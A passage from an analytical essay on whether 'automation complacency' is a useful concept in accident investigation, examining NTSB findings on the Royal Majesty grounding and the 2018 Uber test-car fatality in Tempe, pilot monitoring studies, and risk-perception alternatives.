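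| Complacency means undersampling | A record of where she looked, and a benchmark fixed without reference to the accident | She undersampled, or she did not | If she undersampled, find out why. If not, change the display, the alarm or her workload |
| "Complacency" is a folk model | What each person saw, knew and was trying to do, and what people did on ordinary days | Why the actions made sense at the time, with no verdict on complacency | Change whatever made those actions seem sensible |

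The measured-effect position supports the weakest conclusion about an individual. If an operator was busy and her automation had a good record, she was more likely than usual to miss a failure, just as drivers are more likely to skid on an icy road. This higher risk doesn't show that she neglected her display.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has published long reports on two accidents that make good tests. In one, a camera recorded where the people in charge were looking, but no such record exists for the other.

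### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to its GPS antenna came loose about an hour later. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate didn't account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground on a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board were injured, but the accident cost about $7 million.

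The company required the officers to check the ship's position at least every 30 minutes, and the master (the captain) required them to plot it on the chart every hour. The charts show that they plotted it hourly. Between the failure and the grounding they would have plotted about 33 positions. By their own testimony they took them all from the GPS receiver, so plotting every half hour would only have added more wrong positions.

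What matters more is whether each source they used could have revealed the fault.

| Source | What the officers did with it | Could it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates on the GPS receiver | Plotted them every hour | No |
| The ship's position on the radar map | Relied on it throughout | No, because it came from the GPS receiver |
| The autopilot's position alarm | Waited for it to sound | No, because it compared two estimates that used the same speed and heading readings |
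| The codes "SOL" and "DR" on the GPS receiver | Did not notice them | Yes, they meant that the receiver had lost the satellites |
| Loran-C, which uses radio stations on land | Treated it as a backup | Yes |
| The depth alarm | Left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 | Yes, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding |
| Buoys, shore lights and the colour of the water | Interpreted them by the map, or did nothing about them | Yes |

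The sampling models described earlier concern how often an operator should look at each source. The officers on this ship looked often enough at sources that shared the fault, but too rarely at sources independent of it. A benchmark for the voyage therefore has to specify checks of independent sources.

Such a benchmark is fairly easy to set. The navigator testified that GPS and Loran-C normally agreed to within a mile in the open sea near Bermuda, and to within about 500 metres close to the United States. The ship drifted 17 miles in about 33 hours, an average of half a mile an hour. A comparison at the end of each four-hour watch would have shown a gap of about two miles four hours after the failure, and about 12 miles by noon the next day. Comparing two sets of coordinates takes a minute or so. An investigator could double or halve any of these figures and still conclude that the officers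 should have compared the two systems several times during the voyage.

Nobody recorded whether the officers compared the GPS with the Loran-C. The navigator said he often checked the Loran-C, and the chief officer said he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the real gap by then was about 14 miles. The chief officer also put the Loran-C position to the south-east of the GPS position, when the ship was actually to the west. The NTSB found no sign of a Loran-C malfunction and concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

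Inferring poor monitoring from a miss is sound here, because an ideal checker would hardly ever overlook a 14-mile discrepancy. The miss doesn't show whether the chief officer never looked or looked and misread the numbers.

The two codes on the GPS receiver are a clearer case of looking without seeing. Every hour an officer read the coordinates from a screen about three inches high that also displayed "SOL" and "DR". All the officers knew what the codes meant, but none noticed them. They had sampled the warning about 33 times by a benchmark that counted looks.

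An investigator who treats complacency as a measurable effect would find some of its usual conditions on this ship. The GPS had worked well for more than three years. The second officer, who was on watch when the ship grounded, had learned the system in three weeks on the job, without a simulator or an exam. The ship's officers had met GPS failures before, but those failures were obvious because the map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. In the Berlin experiments, people who had experienced one kind of failure became more careful about that kind only. The officers may similarly have learned to expect an alarm when the GPS failed. Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had warned in 1980 that people come to rely on a backup alarm in place of the instrument it backs up, and the NTSB thought this might have happened here.

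Competition for attention explains much less. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the second officer had two lookouts to help him. The NTSB cited the 1993 paper by Parasuraman's group as evidence that humans are poor monitors of automation, but participants in that study who only had to monitor the automation caught nearly all the failures. Those failures came several times an hour, while the ship's officers had gone years without a silent failure, so the experiment may not apply to them.

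An investigator who rejects the word "complacency" would begin with what the officers saw. The chief officer expected to pass the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes at about 19:15. At 18:45 he detected a radar target seven miles away, at the time, bearing and distance he had predicted for the buoy, and it matched the buoy's position on the map. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the target by eye. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes. He told the master, who had asked three times, that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, and the master was satisfied. The chief officer didn't tell the second officer how he had identified it. All three were confident of the ship's position, but they were relying on a GPS receiver whose antenna cable had broken.

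This account explains their confidence better than calling them complacent does. It also explains why the master's visits to the bridge didn't help, because he checked the plotted positions and the map, and both came from the GPS.

It explains the second officer's conduct less well. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights. He acted on neither report. He never saw the next buoy, but at about 21:45 he told the master that he had. He testified that the GPS showed the ship on track and that the radar had perhaps missed the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again he did nothing. His trust in the GPS may account for his inaction, but he gave the master a false report. The posted bridge procedures told him to call the master if he did not see a navigation mark when expected. An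 investigator can state all this without the word "complacency", and should also ask whether officers on this ship often reported buoys they had only assumed were there.

The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the watch officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge. The finding also lists the company's failure to train them, the design of the equipment and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. In the NTSB's analysis, "complacency" appears only in the title of the 1993 paper. Dekker and Hollnagel could fairly object that "overreliance" is a common substitute for it. But the NTSB gave "overreliance" a definite meaning by saying what the officers should have done, which was to use at least two independent sources of position.

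Most of the remedies would suit all three views. The NTSB asked for alarms that keep sounding until someone silences them. The position receiver's own alarm had sounded for one second, in a room behind the officer's seat, and the installer had not connected the external one. The NTSB also asked manufacturers to build bridges that automatically compare independent position receivers. The autopilot's maker had already written in its instructions that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a faultless system, and that the next step should be to automate the supervision.

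### Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of where the operator looked, which most accident reports lack. A camera faced her throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been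 using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data show that she had not.

In about the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times and so looked back up roughly once every eight seconds. An investigator who only counted looks might consider that attentive. But seven of the looks down lasted at least three seconds, and the last one began six seconds before the impact and lasted five.

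The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from then on the pedestrian was where a driver on a straight road normally looks. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have prevented the collision. An investigator could estimate these times for any stretch of the test route from the car's speed, its brakes and the sight lines, without knowing that anyone had died there. If each hazard took 3.9 seconds to reach the car, six could have appeared and reached it, one after another, during the 26.5-second look.

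Watching the road also required her to give up unusually little. A control room operator who looks at one display has to neglect another, but this operator's job was to watch the road and occasionally touch a tablet. Apart from the tablet, watching the road more would have meant missing only some of the television show. No defensible benchmark allows an operator to look away for this long to watch television, so she undersampled the road and was complacent by Moray's definition.

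The NTSB similarly concluded that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency" and led to her failure to detect the pedestrian in time. In the same passage, it defined complacency as a loss of performance resulting from inadequate monitoring. It cited Parasuraman and Manzey's review and Moray and Inagaki's 2000 paper for this, but did not mention that Moray and Inagaki had set a condition for using the word. The camera record and the braking calculation largely meet that condition anyway.

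The operator's looks down don't show that automation caused her distraction, since people also watch their phones while driving by hand. To test the claim, an investigator would want the camera recordings from her earlier trips, since she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. If her looks down had grown longer over those trips but stayed short whenever she drove by hand, the automation would be a likely cause. The company had cameras in its cars but seldom reviewed the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever reviewed hers.

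The system's behaviour earlier in the trip may also have mattered. About 19 minutes before the crash, it alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, she had experience of failures that came with a warning. The system gave no such warning when it failed to recognise the pedestrian. It detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but classified it variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Its designers had programmed it not to brake for the next second, partly so that the operator could act. It then sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late.

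### The company and the courts

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. The word "complacency" appears only in the NTSB's finding that the company contributed to the crash by lacking adequate ways to address it. The agency also cited the company's weak risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's light supervision of testing.

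Until autumn 2017 the company put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. During automated driving it switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, because their radar might interfere with the company's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. With its standard braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company found 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked recordings infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest.

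An investigator who follows Dekker and Hollnagel would emphasize those 18 people. If rare checks caught that many, phone use was probably more common than the company knew, and the explanation has to cover more than one operator. This operator worked alone, at night, on a loop she knew well, and nobody was reviewing her recordings. The company had never disciplined her and had given her an award for her performance. These facts help explain how she came to watch television at work, but they don't make it reasonable, and she knew enough about the rule to tell investigators that her phone had been in her purse.

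Moray and Inagaki complained that calling an operator complacent blames them for what may be poor design. The NTSB used the word in nearly the opposite way in its report, treating complacency as a predictable hazard of supervising automation that a company relying on human supervision had to plan for. This is the most useful way for an investigator to apply the experimental research, and it doesn't require proving an individual operator's state of mind.

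Most of the changes that followed were to the system. Uber went back to two people per car, kept Volvo's automatic braking active, and stopped suppressing its own system's braking in emergencies. It also installed cameras that sound a chime and send a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. In effect, the company had adopted a crude sampling benchmark and begun recording when drivers fell short of it. After a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, which the NTSB attributed partly to overreliance on automation, the agency had made a similar recommendation for cars sold to the public. It asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether drivers are engaged and to alert those who are not.

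Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker fears that a scientific-sounding label will be treated as a breach of a duty of care. Nobody needed the label for that in Tempe, because Arizona law already required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbade them to watch a video display while driving, and the evidence that mattered was the camera recording and the streaming records. His fear is better founded in cases like the Royal Majesty. If someone had died there and prosecutors had charged the chief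 officer, "overreliance" could have been used in place of evidence of where he looked, because no such evidence existed.

### Rules and what people do

An investigator without a calculated benchmark may instead use the official rules, which have the advantage of having been written before the accident. But if people who do the job well don't follow a rule, the investigator can't infer much about the operator on duty from a violation of it.

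Britain's Civil Aviation Authority advises airline pilots to monitor the flight instruments under autopilot just as they would when flying by hand. The US regulator says that the pilot flying should always be engaged in flying the aircraft, even when the autopilot is controlling it. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) cites an earlier study of how long pilots looked at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is pitching or banking. They spent over 50 per cent of their looking time on it when they flew by hand and only about 20 per cent with the autopilot engaged.

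Jarvis then tracked the eyes of 32 working Boeing 737 pilots in a full-motion simulator. Each crew flew four arrivals into London Heathrow, and the pilots took turns flying and monitoring. The table gives the average number of seconds they spent looking at two displays during a 375-second period.

| | By hand: attitude | Autopilot: attitude | By hand: navigation | Autopilot: navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
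| Pilot flying | 213 | 48 | 18 | 53 |
| Pilot monitoring | 59 | 40 | 36 | 51 |

With the autopilot on, the pilot flying spent less than a quarter as much time looking at the attitude display as when flying by hand. If an investigator used the British advice as the benchmark, the average pilot in this study would be undersampling badly, and so would the average pilot in almost any accident. The investigator therefore couldn't use that benchmark to distinguish crews that crash from crews that don't.

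The difference also makes sense because a pilot flying by hand needs the attitude display from moment to moment to control the aircraft, while a pilot supervising an autopilot needs it mainly to see whether something has gone wrong. Senders and colleagues had expected something like this in 1969.

Common practice isn't a benchmark, because a whole profession can undersample. To judge whether a crew checked its instruments often enough, an investigator would have to calculate how quickly an autopilot failure becomes dangerous, how likely an alarm is to announce it, and what else the pilots need to look at. The calculation should cover both pilots together. Jarvis found that when the pilot flying moved his attention from the attitude display to the navigation display, the pilot monitoring did the same, so neither made up for what the other had stopped watching. He suggested that what investigators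 call inadequate monitoring may really be two people monitoring in parallel. If so, telling each pilot to look harder would help less than giving them different things to watch.

Jarvis also criticised how investigators reach such findings. In 1994 the NTSB found inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents involving flight crews. He pointed out that investigators have no data on where pilots were looking, and infer poor monitoring from the crew's failure to notice something. Dekker cites a comparable count from Australia, where 85 per cent of the safety bureau's 1996 reports referred to a loss of situation awareness. Both figures count investigators' conclusions, so they do not measure how often pilots monitor badly.

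A written rule is a fair standard for judging operators when it takes little effort to follow and the reason for it is plain. Before take-off, pilots are supposed to move the flight controls to confirm that nothing is blocking them. Aerossurance mentions a report by the US business aviation association in which flight data showed that many business pilots weren't doing this check properly. The association brought up complacency, and it could do so without waiting for a crash, because it had recordings of ordinary flights to compare with a rule that nobody has much reason to dispute.

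Even then, Dekker would ask for more than a comparison with a rule. In *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (2019), he contrasts a normative model, which measures an individual's thinking against a standard, with a "sensemaking" model, which looks at how people and equipment come to understand a situation together. In the accident he examines, the crew had no suitable training, written guidance or documentation to protect them from what the automation did, and little chance of having learned about it on the job, so a crew in that position could follow every rule and still not understand what was happening.

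### Risk perception as a replacement

Gemma Innes-Jones proposes dropping "complacency" and asking about risk. An investigator would then ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Someone who didn't see a risk needs information, while someone who accepted one may need different incentives or closer supervision. Innes-Jones gives the example of people who work at height and play down the danger because they have fall protection.

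The distinction helps with both accidents. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty seems not to have seen any risk in leaving the buoy unconfirmed, because the map agreed with the radar. A rule to confirm buoys by eye would help only if he also understood that the map and the chart depended on the same receiver. The Tempe operator's training had covered jaywalking pedestrians and the system's limits, so ignorance is a less likely cause, and more training of the same kind would probably have changed little. But the camera couldn't reveal whether she thought the car would cope or preferred to watch the television show. If an investigator infers "risk tolerance" from the crash alone, the explanation is as circular as "complacency".

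Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered Innes-Jones's approach when it studied the safety of people working on lines open to trains. It had counted 71 incidents in 2015 in which moving trains put such workers at risk. It examined ten near misses closely and judged that five might have been prevented if the person in charge of safety on site or the signallers had perceived the risks better. In more than half of the incidents, conditions on site had changed from the planned system of work. The Branch recommended that Network Rail, which runs the track, review how it develops leadership and risk perception in the staff who lead the work, and how well other staff can challenge unsafe decisions.

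Those findings are more useful than the Branch's figure of 75 per cent for "complacency and over familiarity", because each suggests something to change. The 75 per cent describes how analysts classified accidents and incidents, with no comparison group. Everyone in the team near Doncaster agreed afterwards that complacency had played a part in their near miss. But if most teams in the country walked back along lines with trains running on most days, analysts would find "over familiarity" in most accidents even if it did not affect the likelihood of an accident. To learn whether it did, the Branch would need to know how teams behaved on days when no train came close.
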